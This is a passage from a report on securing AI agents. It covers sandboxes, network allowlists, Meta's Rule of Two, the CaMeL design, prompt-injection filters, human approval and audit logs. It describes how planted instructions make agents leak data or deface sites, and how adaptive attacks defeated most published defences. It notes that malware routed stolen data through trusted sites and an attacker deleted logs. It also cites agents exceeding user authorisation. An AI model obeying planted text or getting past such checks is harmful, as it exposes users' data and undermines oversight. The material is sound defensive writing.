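Even good credentials leak, so a company must be able to revoke them quickly. Revocation takes less effort than most controls but is one of the most neglected, as LiteLLM and Cline both found. The main drawback is that programs still using a revoked credential may fail, which gives staff a reason to put the job off. A company that knows where each key is used can replace it with less disruption.

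None of these defences stops an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Lotfi and colleagues warn that a series of actions can cause harm even when the agent has permission for each one.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits the damage after something has gone wrong. The operating system, or a separate virtual machine, prevents the agent and every program it starts from opening files outside an approved area. The restriction must cover the whole process because an agent can use the command line to get around a check in a single tool.

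A list of permitted network destinations adds a second barrier, because malware that has collected passwords still has to send them somewhere. According to LiteLLM, the malware in March sent its data to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. A person could have overlooked the difference, but a program checking the address against an exact list would have blocked the transfer. The Agent Framework malware used a free public testing service, which few production servers have reason to contact.

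The Nx malware would have been harder to stop because it published the stolen data in the victims' own GitHub accounts, and most developers have to allow connections to GitHub. A list of allowed destinations doesn't separate ordinary uploads from theft when both go to the same site, so the agent's GitHub token has to have narrow permissions as well.

These limits also don't prevent harm done with the access an agent is allowed. The flaw in NemoClaw let an attacker misuse any services the owner had connected, even though the sandbox around the agent kept working.

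Lists of permitted network addresses take effort to maintain. Builds fail when a package moves to a new address, and an agent that researches questions on the open web can't work from a short list. File restrictions are easier to accept and can save time. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts in its internal use by 84 per cent, because the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless action. For coding agents, a sandbox probably gives the most protection for the effort of any agent-specific control. It limits the damage from poisoned packages and planted instructions without having to recognise either.

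### Keeping untrusted text away from privileged actions

Removing any one part of Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out) stops planted text from making an agent leak data. For example, an agent that summarises private email is much safer if it can't send messages or load web pages, because planted instructions then can't make it send the data out.

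In October 2025 Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work unsupervised. Its actions need human approval or another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting files, which can do harm even if no data leaves.

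The rule is simple enough to use in a design meeting, but designers can easily misjudge which properties an agent has. Cline's bug-sorting helper seemed to have no access to anything sensitive, but it shared saved files with the job that held the publishing credentials. The rule also permits some dangerous designs. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can change a public website has only two of the properties, yet a planted instruction could still make it deface the site.

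The owner of a personal assistant wants it to read incoming email, look things up in private files and send replies, which requires all three properties. Under Meta's rule, the owner has to approve the replies or give up one of these functions.

#### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, which is designed to keep all three functions while controlling how they interact. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a colleague's address in meeting notes and send that colleague a document.

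One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to find the address in the notes and send the document to it. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the notes. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before sending anything, it checks a policy on who may receive the document.

Text planted in the notes can't add a new step, because the program was complete before either model read them. It could still make the second model return an attacker's address. The software records that the address came from the notes, so under the policy it can block the message or ask the user. Neither protection requires a model to recognise the attack.

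The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, with malicious instructions planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. The loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee of this kind, but the result comes from one benchmark, and CaMeL also has to make extra model calls.

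CaMeL's guarantee covers only what its policies cover. Planted text can still make the second model give a false summary, which a person may act on. Someone also has to write policies for every tool, and policies that are too strict will keep interrupting the user. CaMeL is least suited to tasks where the agent can't plan ahead. A coding agent investigating a bug has to decide what to do next based on what it reads, and CaMeL is designed to remove that influence.

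In later work, Lotfi and colleagues accept that separating data from control reduces the danger of a single planted instruction, but say existing methods don't deal with attacks that persist through many steps. Their paper sets out research problems and contains no measurements of its own.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and looks closely at 22 that released code, data or other test materials. Most of the evidence concerns single agents, with much less on long tasks or groups of agents. The studies measured success in different ways, so it is hard to compare defences across them. Few tested defences against attackers who knew about them and adapted. The survey covers a selected group of studies, but its findings are a good reason to treat any single security score with caution.

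### Filters and human approval

A prompt-injection filter examines text before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. Filters are popular because a company can add one without redesigning the agent. They can warn the owner that someone is attempting an attack, and they can stop careless ones.

Prompt-injection defences are much weaker against an attacker who keeps trying. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

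A filter can also block nearly every attempt and still fail against a persistent attacker. If it blocks 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this. The filter is still worth having if its false alarms are tolerable and a single failure can't lead to disaster.

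Human approval seems more dependable, since a person can notice that a payment makes no sense. But Lotfi and colleagues observe that one agent may make thousands of tool calls while its operator reviews only a handful. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Still, someone who has approved the last fifty requests is likely to read the next one less carefully.

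Anthropic's automatic mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. In the company's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised. These results suggest that it is a better replacement for a tired reviewer than for a careful one. The sample of 52 is small and mostly concerns overeager agents, so the 17 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop skilled attackers.

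Approving actions one at a time can also miss violations that arise only from several actions together. Lotfi and colleagues describe a hospital agent that brings forward several patients' discharges. Each decision has a good reason, but together they break a rule on how long patients must stay under observation. A person reviewing each request separately would approve them all. The researchers want software to check the whole sequence against the organisation's written rules, and say that no system in use does this yet.

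Until one does, approval works best for a few actions that are damaging if wrong and hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting records. The request should state the amount, the recipient and where the instruction came from, because a reviewer can judge little from the tool's name alone.

### Inventories and logs

A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. For an agent, the list must also include its models, standing instructions, skills and MCP servers. The list prevents very few attacks, but a company can use it to check within minutes whether a new warning applies to it. Lotfi and colleagues cite a count of 99 MCP-related vulnerabilities in 2025, and a company that doesn't know which servers its staff use can't tell which of these affect it.

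The list must include indirect components. According to the account on FutureSearch's website, LiteLLM had arrived on McMahon's computer with an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor, so a search of the company's own applications wouldn't have found it.

A list of server names can also be falsely reassuring, because it doesn't show when a server's code changes. The email server postmark-mcp behaved correctly for fifteen releases before its publisher added the line that copied users' messages. Recording each version and its hash would reveal that the code had changed, though someone would still have to find out why. For a remote server, the company can record the tool descriptions and get a warning when they change, but it can't see the code behind them.

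Keeping the inventory current takes the most effort, because agents can find and install new tools while they work. A list updated once a year will soon be wrong. It is more reliable to have the agent's own software record each component as it loads, and to scan computers for unregistered agents.

Activity logs record what the agent did with those components. A useful log connects the user's request, the text the agent read, each tool call and its result. It should also record which model handled each step, since some gateways choose a model for every request and an attacker may try to steer a request to a less careful one. Lotfi and colleagues think agents could eventually be easier to audit than the people they replace, because software can record every action in a consistent form. Log formats currently differ, and recording is usually optional.

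Logs cost money to store and may contain customers' private messages and credentials. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that a customer's safety check could cause the gateway to copy whole requests, including their keys, into its spending records. Administrators and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could read those keys in plain text. Software should remove credentials before it writes a log, and old entries should expire.

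The log also has to be out of the attacker's reach. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October deleted the records of the pipeline jobs within minutes. A copy on a separate system, written by an account that could add entries but not remove them, would have survived, though someone would still have had to read it. If an automatic alert had gone to an engineer on duty when the attacker changed LiteLLM's release rules, it might have come early enough to stop the malicious version.
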